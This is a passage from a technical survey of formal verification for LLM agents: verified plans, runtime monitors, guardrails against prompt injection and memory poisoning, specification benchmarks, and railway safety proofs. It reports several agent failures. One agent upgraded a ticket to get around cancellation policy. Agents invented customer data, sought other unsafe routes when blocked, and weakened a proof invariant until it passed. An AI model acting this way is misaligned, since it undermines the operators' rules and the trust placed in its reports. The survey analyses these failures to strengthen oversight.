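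For the policy check, Soteria adds a log of tool calls that exists only in the proof. Each entry holds a call's position in the sequence, its arguments and its result. The first rule then becomes a formula about the log, which must hold wherever the plan ends:

∀c ∈ Cancel. ∃f ∈ NoFlown. f ≺ c ∧ f.reservation = c.reservation ∧ f.result = true

The formula requires every cancellation to come after a check that found no flown flights on the same reservation. On the path to "Done", the log contains a cancellation but no check, so no suitable f exists and Dafny reports an error. Soteria returns the failed rule to the model, which can retry up to eight times. Because the formula requires the check's result to be true, the repaired plan must both make the missing call and branch on its result, refusing to cancel if somebody has already flown.

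The proof also tracks which tool results each variable depends on, so a rule can require that a refund amount come from the reservation record. This stops the model from making up the amount.

Common procedures become *sub-plans* with their own contracts. For example, the cancellation sub-plan requires a valid reservation number and guarantees that the reservation ends up cancelled or, if policy forbids this, unchanged. A larger plan can call the sub-plan like a tool and rely on its contract alone. In a test on airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 38 of 60 plans passed all checks without sub-plans, and 65 of 68 passed with them. The median plan also shrank from 11 states to 8.

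### From the verified plan to the tool calls

The proof assumes that the tools behave as their contracts specify and that the plan contains no loops, so a refund plan with three attempts would have to write out the stages of each attempt separately. The proof does not cover timeouts. If a call fails during execution, Soteria returns the error to the model, which may try again and, without an idempotency key, could pay the customer twice.

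By default, the plan only guides the model, which receives it as a flowchart that shrinks as results come in. Suppose the customer also asks the agent to look up a second reservation, RES456. The plan has no step for this, but the lookup breaks no rule, so the runtime monitor allows it. In an optional strict mode, the agent may take only the steps in the plan, so Soteria would block the lookup. Strict mode makes the proof apply to what the agent does, but it accepts only fully verified plans and blocks some harmless requests. The published results are for the default mode.

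### Results on 207 tasks

He et al. tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, in which a simulated customer talks to the agent, and on 43 longer tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark, which involve files and documents. Using four models, they compared Soteria with four alternatives: no safeguard, a language model that judges each call (NeMo Guardrails), and two rule-based monitors (AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts). A task counts as a success only if the outcome is right and the agent breaks no rule. The table gives Soteria's success rates, with the best alternative's rates in brackets.

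| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% (50.0%) | 35.1% (20.2%) | 11.6% (2.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% (36.0%) | 45.6% (38.6%) | 16.3% (2.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% (30.0%) | 56.1% (31.6%) | 9.3% (4.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% (56.0%) | 90.4% (46.5%) | 18.6% (11.6%) |

With Soteria, every run on every benchmark obeyed all the rules, while no alternative scored above 93%. The monitor enforces the same formulas that are used to score conformance, so a working monitor should score close to 100% whatever the model does.

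The formulas also do not rule out everything the policy forbids. In one run without safeguards, the agent upgraded a ticket to business class, which makes a reservation cancellable, and then cancelled it. According to He et al., the policy does not permit this workaround. But the 24 airline formulas they list would allow it, provided the agent checked for flown flights and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade.

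Soteria had the highest success rate in all twelve comparisons, though its lead for GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks is fragile. Over five further runs with only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested, gained 32 points on airline tasks and 44 on retail with Soteria. Without a safeguard, it often gathered all the information for a retail task and then passed the customer to a human. It then took the expected action in only 57% of the tasks that required a change to an order, but it always did so when given a plan. Stronger models were in use by the end of 2026 and may need this kind of prompting less.

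On Toolathlon, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks without Soteria's safeguards, though it broke rules in more than half of those. With the safeguards, it completed 18.6%.

### How much the proof contributes

To separate the effects of the components, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Rule violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Rule violations |
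|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With sub-plans as well | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the monitor as well | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification alone barely helped. The rise from 44% to 46% is one task out of 50, and Gemini 3 Flash did not improve at all. One reason is that many plans without sub-plans never passed the checks. Sub-plans largely solved that problem, but GPT-5.4-mini still broke a rule in a fifth of the tasks. Nearly all its plans with sub-plans were verified, so most of these violations probably happened because the model did not follow its plan.

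The monitor made the largest difference. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent completed 62% of the tasks both with and without the monitor, but without it the agent broke rules in many of them. So the agent could usually find a permitted route when the monitor blocked a forbidden one.

The experiment did not test a monitor combined with an unverified plan, so we can't tell how much verification adds once a monitor is in place. The results are good evidence for giving an agent a plan and a monitor together, but they only weakly support the claim that the plan needs to be verified.

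### Runs that obey every rule and still fail

Even with Opus 4.6, 6 of the 50 airline tasks and 35 of the 43 Toolathlon tasks failed under Soteria without any rule violations. The proof does not rule out such failures, because it covers the policy and a contract that the agent can also satisfy by refusing. For example, if a customer has two cancellable reservations and the model puts the wrong reservation number into the plan, every check passes and the agent cancels the wrong trip.

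He and colleagues define a formal goal for each task. For the cancellation, the goal is that the database lists RES123 as cancelled at the end. But they use this goal only to score the run afterwards, and Dafny never proves that the plan achieves it. To prove that in advance, somebody would have to derive the goal from what the customer wrote and supply contracts strong enough to imply it.

### Letting the model write the formal model

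Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, checked plans against their goals using PlanBench, a set of problems that each describe a starting situation, the available actions, a goal and a proposed plan in plain language. Language models translated each problem into the input language of NuSMV, a model checker. The translation included a true-or-false variable for each fact, preconditions and effects for each action, and a variable that runs the actions in the planned order. It expressed the goal as F(goal), meaning that the goal is eventually true. For comparison, the same models also judged directly whether each plan was valid.

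| Model | Method | No verdict | Accuracy where there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Model checking | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | Model checking | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% |

Both models did better without the model checker. If missing verdicts count as errors, GPT-5 classified about 89% of the plans correctly using NuSMV, which took three times as long as judging them directly. Its mistakes were mostly cautious, since 99.4% of the plans it accepted were valid.

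NuSMV's search is reliable, so the errors probably come from the translation. Ramani and colleagues found cases in which GPT-5's formal model passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. Like a plan validator, NuSMV relies on the stated effects of each action without checking them, so it can accept a plan that would not work. A person can read the formal model and spot such a mistake, which is not possible with a bare "valid". Formal checking might also do better on plans too long for a language model to judge by reading, but Ramani and colleagues did not test those separately.

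*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a system for training agents that represents workflows formally in the proof language Lean 4. Code checks the properties that a program can decide, and a language model judges those that need interpretation, which would include whether a reply answers the customer's question. The system uses the results as rewards during training.

### Rules that the user confirms

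A person can also review the rules before the plan is checked. In *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 drafts a plan, extracts rules from the user's request, and translates them into temporal logic and then back into English. The user confirms or corrects the rules. The model checker PRISM then tests the plan against them, and GPT-4 gets up to three attempts to pass. The user can also make a rule less strict with a slider. The system then enforces it only some of the time, so a plan that breaks it can still count as valid.

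One of their examples is a version of the puzzle about the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. A counsellor must escort three relatives, P2, P3 and P4, to another room, one at a time, and may not leave P3 alone with either of the others. After several failed attempts, the imagined user relaxes a rule to let the counsellor take P2 and P4 together.

But the puzzle has a solution that breaks no rule. The counsellor takes P3 across, returns and takes P2 across, brings P3 back, takes P4 across, and returns for P3. PRISM only checks whether the proposed plan breaks a rule, so repeated failures do not show that the rules are too strict. A classical planner that searches all possible plans could have found this solution, so the hospital's rule could have stayed in place.

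In the user study, 12 people each worked through two of three scenarios, with the full system and with parts of it removed. They rated output quality, usefulness, ease of use and satisfaction, and Lee and colleagues report improvements in perceived quality, usability and satisfaction. These ratings measure how good people thought the plans were, so they are not evidence that more of the plans were correct. A model checker's approval may itself raise people's opinion of a plan.

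### Proving the guard correct

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies the program that checks the agent's actions, but not the agent's plan. Given a request such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses", a language model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with a precondition and a postcondition. The verifier Nagini then tries to prove the Hoare triple {precondition} function {postcondition}. During execution, the function checks each action the agent proposes.

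A language model extracts the function's arguments, such as a list of recipients, from the agent's text. The proof shows that the function handles the list correctly, but not that the list is right. In an example from the system's prompt, the text identifies one recipient only by name, but the extracted list includes an email address for that person that appears nowhere in the text.

The main test used the Agent Security Bench, in which attackers try to manipulate agents through planted instructions or corrupted memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, 51.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 42.1% of its tasks. With VeriGuard, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 63.3%. A simpler guardrail, which just uses a language model to check whether an action complies with the policy, also stopped every attack on all four models tested, but with it the Gemini 2.5 Flash agent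 completed only 40.2% of its tasks.

Two further results suggest that the proof was not the cause of this difference. When Miculicich and colleagues added their components in sequence, the attack rate had already fallen to zero before they added formal verification. And the number of completed tasks depended heavily on what happened after the function detected a violation:

| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
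|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain it and block the suspicious call | 0% | 63.3% |

When VeriGuard blocked tool calls without an explanation, it did only slightly better than the simpler guardrail. As with Soteria, the agent did best when the system both blocked calls and gave some guidance on how to continue. A proof can still rule out rare errors in the function even if the benchmark does not trigger them, but these numbers do not measure that benefit.

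### A review of 38 studies

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. It finds that methods which check a plan in advance mostly need a finite workflow fixed beforehand, while many agents decide what to do as they go. The verified systems handled plans of 5 to 30 actions. Runtime monitors can handle plans that change, but their guarantees cover only one or a few steps.

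Some of the results are useful within these limits. A tool called AgentProof checked 18 agent workflows. It found structural defects in 27% of them, and 55% failed a rule requiring human approval. Each check took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

Another system, Agent-C, enforces rules while the model is still generating a tool call and steers the model towards a permitted alternative. Dantas and colleagues report that it raised GPT-5's conformance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), which describes Agent-C, lets rules refer only to results that tools have already returned. A rule can require a successful check of whether a flight has been flown before a cancellation, but it cannot refer to what the cancellation call will return.

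The review's searches ended in May 2026, before Soteria appeared, and a single reviewer made the original selection. When the team repeated the search in September, three reviewers agreed on ten further studies that the first search should have found. The team also rated the certainty of nine main findings and gave seven the lowest grade, "Very Low", which it defines as meaning that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

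### Blocking 94% of unsafe actions

In an experiment with customer-service agents, a verifier blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. In their review, Dantas and colleagues infer that agents look for another unsafe route when a monitor blocks the first. They treat the experiment's finding as the most consequential one but give it their lowest grade, because it rests on one study in one domain, with no confidence interval for either percentage.

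The original experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, ran 2,970 episodes of airline and retail tasks with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The verifier was no formal tool. It was the same small model with a different prompt, and after three rejections in a row the system let the last proposal through. This happened in only 28 episodes, so it had little effect on the results. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed both safely and correctly:

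| Model and domain | No verifier | Verifier with general checks | Verifier with the policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, so the verifier cannot have caused the low figures, and it may have helped GLM-4-9B slightly. The table does not support the review's version of the claim, that "enforcement reduces" safe success. The experiment does show that these models rarely recovered from a rejection. After at least one intervention, they completed between 6% and 26% of their tasks, safely or not.

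The 94% figure is for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. A separate audit found invented data, such as made-up customer details, in 93.7% of that model's retail episodes across all three designs. If the verifier had stopped 94% of such violations, the audit should have found far fewer, so the two figures probably measure different things.

In one episode of the study, a customer did not want to give any personal data. The agent invented the name "John Doe" and the postcode 12345 and looked them up. The tool returned an account, and the agent went on to complete the task. Sah and colleagues propose that software reject any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. The rule would also have to accept names that customers have typed themselves.

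A formal monitor would catch the invented name only if somebody had written a rule about where data must come from. Soteria can express such rules, but its retail formula for authentication requires only that a customer lookup precede any change to an order. The search for John Doe is a customer lookup, so it satisfies the formula.

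## Experiments on whether a formal specification says what was meant

Soteria's authentication rule is a specification that does not match what the shop meant, because a search for an invented customer satisfies it. Researchers have begun to measure how often language models write such specifications and to look for ways to catch the mistakes.

### Two ways to remove duplicates

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program that keeps one copy of each number returns [1, 2, 3, 4], and a program that drops every repeated number returns [1, 3, 4]. Both programs fit the request, and a language model will typically write the first without asking.

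A postcondition can specify whether removing duplicates from a list means keeping one copy of each repeated number or none. For a user who wants none kept, and so expects [1, 3, 4] from a list in which 2 occurs twice, Lahiri writes two conditions: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. These rule out [1, 2, 3, 4], but they allow [1, 1, 3, 4] because they don't limit how often a number may occur in the result. A program could therefore meet this specification and still add a duplicate.

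### Faults that a type checker accepts

Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, wrote several specifications, most of them deliberately faulty, for the trivial task of returning any integer y greater than a given integer x. They checked whether each postcondition accepts right answers (x + 1 and x + 2) and rejects wrong ones (x and x − 1). They also checked whether each precondition admits the inputs −1, 0 and 1, on which the program has to work.

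| Precondition | Postcondition | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | y > x | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| None | y ≥ x | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| None | y = x + 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| x > 0 | y > x | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| False | y > x | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The postcondition y ≥ x is too weak, and y = x + 1 is stricter than the request. The last specification is vacuous because its precondition is never true, yet it scores perfectly on both tests of the postcondition.

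A specification can also describe the wrong relation, for instance by comparing the payment with the ticket price instead of the refund due. Tests may miss this error because the ticket price and the refund due are equal whenever the airline refunds the full fare.

### Where the figure of 24.8% comes from

In their review, Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents. Their main evidence is how rarely models translated correctly into PDDL, the standard input language of automated planners, on the benchmark in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o got 24.8% of translations right without extra training, and Gemma 2 27B got 34.2% right after training on the benchmark's own examples.

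The benchmark has 145,918 descriptions of planning problems, generated from templates, each with a reference translation into PDDL. The problems involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The model receives a description and the available actions, and must write the starting state and the goal in PDDL. Because one goal can be written in many ways, Zuo and colleagues turn the model's translation and the reference into graphs, add every fact that the goal implies, and test whether the graphs match.

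Of GPT-4o's translations, 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, so anyone who checked only for a working plan would have accepted almost four times as many translations as were correct. Some errors were not misreadings, though. The models often declared object types that these versions of the problems do not use, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored those declarations.

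Newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave three of them about 60 problems from the same benchmark, with up to two chances to repair each answer. The table shows how many final translations were equivalent to the reference:

| Model | Description only | With one worked example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
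| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The old figures are therefore no longer evidence that models cannot translate such descriptions. But these descriptions are more explicit than what most customers write (for example, "b1 is on the table").

On problems that also involve time and quantities, Opus 4.7's translations passed the automatic checks in 93% to 100% of cases but matched the reference in only 22% to 25%. The comparison with the reference is very strict. On the simpler problems, it rejected 23% of the translations the model wrote without a worked example, although all of those were equivalent to the reference. So we don't know how many of the harder translations were wrong.

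### Goals that cannot be expressed

In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) used 90 goals written by employees of their company, which uses planners to test video games. People with no PDDL experience wrote more than half of the goals. For half of the 90, the correct response was to say that the goal could not be expressed with the available objects and facts.

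Six models from 2025 gave correct answers 92% to 96% of the time. In 18 of their 33 combined errors, a model wrote a formula for a goal that could not be expressed. This is the more dangerous mistake, because the planner may find a plan for something nobody asked for and report success. An earlier prompt had produced many such answers, so Balyo and colleagues added to the prompt a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible. An airline's agent would need similar instructions to handle a request like "Refund me and make sure this never happens again."

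### When the reference answer is wrong

The benchmarks VERINA, with 189 tasks, and CLEVER, with 161, test how well language models write specifications for programs in the proof language Lean. Each task has a reference specification. CLEVER hides it from the model and checks whether the generated specification agrees with it. *VERINA* (2025) describes a two-stage check in which language models first try to prove that the generated specification matches the reference, and the benchmark then also checks it using examples of right and wrong outputs.

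Comparing results requires care with terms, because *VERINA* calls a specification "sound" if it rejects wrong outputs and "complete" if it accepts right ones, while Lahiri uses the two words the other way round.

Nair and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 on all 350 tasks in four set-ups. Depending on the set-up and benchmark, between 69% and 96% of attempts produced a specification that Lean accepted as well formed. But the prover showed that the specification was equivalent to the reference in at most 2.1% of cases.

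The other 98% may still be correct, because failing to find a proof does not show that a specification is wrong. In one task, a program has to remove duplicates from a list and sort it. GPT-5.6's specification and the reference describe the same result in different terms, but the prover found no proof. The specification also scored zero on the example outputs, because the test software could not evaluate the formula. Across all 756 attempts at the VERINA tasks, the test software recorded 469 failures. The software itself produced an error in 357 of these, and in the other 112 there was too little evidence to confirm a mistake in the specification. The experiment therefore gives no usable estimate of how often GPT-5.6 misstates a requirement.

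The reference can also be wrong. CLEVER's reference for the area of a triangle with base a and height h was presumably meant to require that the area is 0 if a is 0, and otherwise that twice the area divided by a equals h. A misplaced bracket puts the second requirement inside the first, so the second applies only when a is 0. The reference therefore accepts 999 as the area of a triangle with base 2 and height 3. GPT-5.6 correctly wrote ah/2, which is not equivalent to the reference.

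Benchmarks for temporal logic have similar problems. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) presents a system that translates English into temporal logic, and reports removing 48.43% of the data in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. The system scored 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered sets. Low scores on unfiltered data may therefore partly reflect bad questions. But filtering also removes ambiguous requests, the ones an agent most needs to handle well.

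### Checks that need no reference answer

An airline that writes a new refund rule has no reference to compare it with, but it can test the rule on *examples* before anyone has written the program. Someone collects cases with known right outcomes, and the specification has to accept all of them.

Even an empty specification accepts every right outcome, so the engineer also makes *mutations*, small changes that turn a right outcome into a wrong one, and checks that the specification rejects the results. Changing [1, 3, 4] to [1, 1, 3, 4] would have exposed the gap in the duplicates example.

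Lahiri reports that this check, using automated tests with altered outputs, found a gap in a GPT-4 specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". The specification was for finding the elements that two arrays have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both arrays, with no repeats. But an empty result always satisfies it, even when the arrays have elements in common. In the same evaluation, the tests found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent.

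For an agent, the engineer can mutate the plan, for instance by deleting the check for flown flights or adding a second payment. A mutation that upgrades a ticket just before cancelling it would have exposed the loophole in Soteria's airline rules, but a person or program would have had to produce that mutation first.

*Round-trip translation*, used in VeriPlan, turns the formula back into English so that the user can compare it with the original request. But the English may be as ambiguous as that request. Both specifications for the list program could be translated as "the result contains no duplicates", and a user would approve this whichever behavior they wanted. Showing the user the two possible outputs, [1, 2, 3, 4] and [1, 3, 4], would work better.

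Another approach is to compare several candidate specifications. *NeuroSTAR* has several generators write a formula each, then uses differences in the formulas' meanings to guide the generators towards a single version. The subtitle of *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) refers to sufficiency, necessity and graphs of which statements entail which, and the paper's material includes safety properties for Amazon's cloud services. The "strong" specification for common elements is necessary but not sufficient, since every right answer satisfies it but so do some wrong ones. Comparing candidates finds only the points on which they differ. If every candidate defines "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy, the comparison will find no difference on that point, and the user who wanted [1, 3, 4] will get the wrong program.

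Asking a language model to judge the translation has so far been unreliable. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their model critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. Three of the 12 translations the critic had accepted were unfaithful to the description, and eight of the 12 it had rejected were faithful. The sample is small, and a stronger model might do better than GPT-4.1-mini, the critic in their main experiments.

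The most direct check is to ask the user. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds an input on which they differ, and asks which output is right. If the user wants the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A "no" means the result should contain each element only once. In a study of 15 professional developers, cited by Lahiri, participants correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, up from 40% without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems.

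### The case for intent formalisation

Lahiri argues that the key task for reliable AI-written software is *intent formalisation*, automatically turning an informal request into specifications that a machine can check. Models now produce code faster than people can review it, and the tools for checking code against a specification are mature but useless without one. Language models can draft specifications, but only the user can say whether a draft is right. Lahiri therefore sees validating specifications as the bottleneck, and the practical aim is to get as much assurance as possible from each question to the user.

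On this view, a team can start with a few tests where a request is most likely to be misunderstood, and write full specifications only where the stakes justify it. There is evidence for both lighter and fuller specification. Postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of faults from Java projects. For fuller specification, 3DGen turned the written standards for 20 network formats into formal specifications, from which a compiler produced provably correct parsers.

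Much of this evidence comes from Lahiri's own research group and, as Lahiri acknowledges, mainly from benchmark problems. Network standards are also much more complete than most requests to an agent. A parser may run for years, so it is worth asking its designers many questions, but I expect that a customer owed 120 euros will not answer ten questions about what "refunded" means. An airline could validate its general refund policy thoroughly, since every case uses it, and ask the customer only whether a voucher is acceptable.

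### A model that writes and repairs refinements

Writing an Event-B development by hand takes training and time. In *Event-B Agent*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write one from a list of requirements in English. Their system selects which requirements to introduce at each refinement step, writes the machines and gluing invariants, and runs a model checker and theorem provers on them. When a proof obligation fails, it repairs the model or the proof and tries again.

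The evaluation covered 27 systems, including classic examples collected by Abrial, which GPT-5 may have seen in training. Each system had 182 proof obligations on average and took about 74 minutes. The provers discharged 97.9% of the obligations in the final models. By the paper's measure, the models fulfilled 93.8% of the requirements, compared with 75.8% for the best competing approach. Refinement helped most on the nine most complex systems, where the models fulfilled 93.7% of the requirements with it and 75.5% without it. But on those systems, 18% of the obligations that link one refinement level to the next remained unproved, so some refinement chains were not fully verified.

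The measure of fulfilment also doesn't test whether a formula means the same as the English requirement. GPT-5 labels each part of the model with the requirement it represents, and a requirement counts as fulfilled if the obligations for that part are proved.

One of the paper's repairs made a proof obligation succeed by weakening the invariant. The task is to find the position j of the smallest value in a list, and the requirement is that at the end j is a valid position and holds the smallest value. GPT-5's first invariant was that if a result has been found, the value at j is the smallest. The proof obligation failed because "the value at j" has no meaning if j is not a valid position. The agent then changed the invariant to say that if a result has been found *and j is a valid position*, the value at j is the smallest. The obligation now succeeds, but the invariant no longer requires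 j to be valid. This did no harm here because the model's final event ensures that j is valid.

The agent may also add axioms. If a proof needs x = y and the model establishes only f(x) = f(y), one of the repair rules is to assume, where suitable, that f(x) = f(y) implies x = y. In a refund model, this could mean assuming that two bookings under the same name belong to the same customer. The proof would then succeed, and the airline might pay the wrong person. Somebody should therefore review every axiom the agent adds, treating it as a new domain assumption.

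### People misread temporal logic too

Trained people also make such mistakes. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen, Nelson and Krishnamurthi, 2022) studied how learners and researchers understand linear temporal logic, using three written surveys and interviews in which participants thought aloud. Participants translated between formulas and English in both directions, and judged whether particular runs satisfied a formula. They made the most errors when translating English into formulas, as specification writers must. Researchers in formal methods and robotics made errors similar to the learners'.

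One typical mistake is to leave out "always". Somebody who wants every refund that falls due to be paid eventually might write

due ⇒ ◇paid

with ⇒ read as a plain "if … then", which applies only to the first moment of a run. If no refund is due at that moment, the formula is true whatever happens later, even if the airline never pays anyone. The correct version is

□(due ⇒ ◇paid)

These participants and the language models worked on different questions, so their results do not show which are more accurate. The results suggest that a person's approval of a formula is limited evidence that it is right. Reviewers are more likely to notice the missing "always" if they also see a run that the formula allows, such as one in which a refund falls due on Tuesday and nobody ever pays it.

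### What a hidden answer cannot measure

The VERINA task about sorting a list asks for a program that "removes all duplicates". For the input [5, 2, 2, 5], the reference requires [2, 5]. If the phrase instead means removing every value that appears more than once, the right answer is an empty list. A model gets full marks for guessing the reference's reading and zero for choosing the other, and the benchmark gives no credit for asking what the user wanted.

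Real users may not have a settled answer either. A customer who asks for a refund may never have thought about vouchers or bank fees. Asking about these can lead the customer to form a preference, which no reference written beforehand could have contained.

A field study could measure some of this by asking customers, after the agent has finished, whether the result was what they wanted. It would then compare their answers with the specification the agent worked from. It would miss problems that customers never notice.

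## Industrial projects: what was proved and what was assumed

A metro operator can spend years deciding what its software must do, but a customer who wants a refund can't be expected to do the same. Industrial projects therefore show how far refinement can go when people have time to write the specification carefully. For each project, we can ask what the top-level statement was, how many levels of refinement were below it, what the engineers assumed or tested, and what happened in service.

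### The software of Paris metro line 14

Line 14, which opened in 1998, was the first fully automated line run by RATP, the Paris transport operator. Its safety software locates each train, supervises its speed and applies the brakes when necessary. The engineers developed it with the B method, the predecessor of Event-B, which refines a software specification until a translator can turn it into code. The number of refinement levels varies by component. In *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026) report that the models contained more than 115,000 lines of B, from which the translator generated an Ada program.

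The top-level claim proved was that the program meets its specification. The engineers relied on this proof instead of unit tests, which check each component separately, but they still tested the components together and the system as a whole. According to 2001 slides on the website of Atelier B, the main toolset for the B method, the method covered only sequential code that runs without interruption, not real-time behaviour or the underlying basic software. The proof could therefore show that the program issues a braking command, but not that the command arrives in time.

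ClearSy, which makes Atelier B, reports in *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* that the safety software was still at version 1.0 in 2007 and that nobody had found a bug in it. Engineers have since used B in the same way for an airport shuttle at Roissy, New York's Canarsie line and Alstom's Urbalis 400, a train control system now running on more than 100 lines.

The proved software also reads data about the line, such as the positions of switches and the permitted speeds. Siemens proved its control software for the San Juan metro in B, but the proofs assumed certain facts about the track layout. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues explain in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* that these assumptions had to be validated separately. Siemens later used the model checker ProB for such checks on several lines. Ter Beek and colleagues report that in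 an early trial, the testers expected ProB to find three errors in deliberately corrupted data, but it also found a fourth, a real defect that manual review had missed. However, ProB checks the data against rules, so it cannot detect data that obey every rule but do not match the actual track.

A second gap is that the specification itself may be wrong. The B proofs for Urbalis 400 showed that the software followed its specification, but not that the specified algorithms keep trains apart. ClearSy, Alstom and the University of Düsseldorf therefore built Event-B models that relate trains' actual positions to the zones the software calculates for them.

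### No collisions on New York's Flushing line

ClearSy's proof for the Flushing line of the New York subway began with the safety of the whole railway (Sabatier and Burdy, 2013, *New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification*). Trackside computers called zone controllers give each train a limit it must not pass, and an onboard computer brakes the train in time. An older system, the *interlocking*, operates the signals and locks the switches.

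ClearSy proved that trains never exceed their speed limits, never collide, and never derail on an unlocked or wrongly set switch. To make the last two claims precise, the team stated that at every moment each train has a *protection zone* with three properties:

- The train is inside the zone, and its own brakes would keep it there if the zone stopped changing.
- The zone contains only locked switches and no obstacle other than the train itself.
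- No two zones overlap.

Without the condition about brakes, two trains that crashed at the border between their zones could satisfy the definition, because each would have kept the other from leaving its zone.

The proof is by induction, like the proof of an Event-B invariant. Every event that extends, shortens or splits a zone must preserve the three properties. The proof depends on further proofs that each train correctly determines its position and speed, that it never passes its limit, and that any track the zone controllers treat as free is free. These are accuracy subgoals in the KAOS sense, and each relies on assumptions about brakes, gradients, sensors or drivers.

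One assumption was that an axle with brakes but no motor never spins faster than the train is moving. Sabatier and Burdy point out that this can be false if the axle is turning fast on a slippery rail while the train slows sharply. The team kept the assumption because it considered such cases unrealistic. ClearSy listed all the assumptions in a plain-English "book of assumptions", with advice on who could validate each one.

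### A train stopped beside the signal

A simplified example from the same project shows how exact these assumptions have to be. A signal protects a switch, and an operator wants to cancel a train's route and move the switch. If a train is already in the approach zone before the signal, the interlocking turns the signal red but keeps the switch locked for a time T. The assumptions are that any train whose driver can see the red signal stops in less than T, and within a distance shorter than both the approach zone and the stretch from which the driver can see the signal.

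There are two cases:

- The train has not yet entered both stretches when the operator cancels the route. It then has enough room to stop before the signal.
- The train is already in both stretches. It then stops before T has passed, while the switch is still locked. If it has stopped beyond the signal, the interlocking detects it there and keeps the switch locked.

It follows that no train beyond the signal ever meets an unlocked switch, provided that the driver loses sight of the signal at the same point where the interlocking detects the train. In practice, the driver loses sight of the signal slightly before the front of the train reaches it, and the interlocking detects the train only slightly after it passes the signal. If a train stops between these two points, the driver cannot see the red signal and the interlocking has not detected the train. After time T the switch unlocks, and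 the driver may set off towards it.

How much a team has to assume depends on where its proof stops. In this example, the engineers could assume the delay T or prove it from the relays' wiring diagrams. Proving it takes more work, but then somebody only has to check that the relays follow the diagrams. For the Flushing line, ClearSy included algorithms in its analysis, such as the one that estimates speed from wheel sensors, but excluded the program code and the internal design of the interlocking.

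A good service record is weak evidence for a claim of this kind. The safety target for head-on collisions is less than one per billion hours, or about one in 114,000 years. If the true rate were a thousand times higher, a line running day and night for 25 years would still have about an 80% chance of no collision.

### A condition that nobody had written down

RATP asked ClearSy for a similar proof for Octys, a train control system whose parts come from different suppliers. The concern, according to Comptier, Déharbe and colleagues (2017) in *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System*, was that every part might meet its requirements while the whole system was still unsafe, as can happen when someone splits a goal into subgoals and leaves one out. The team wanted a proof that did not depend on the design of the old interlocking, so they assumed that the interlocking had been safe before Octys and set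 out to prove that each Octys function keeps it safe.

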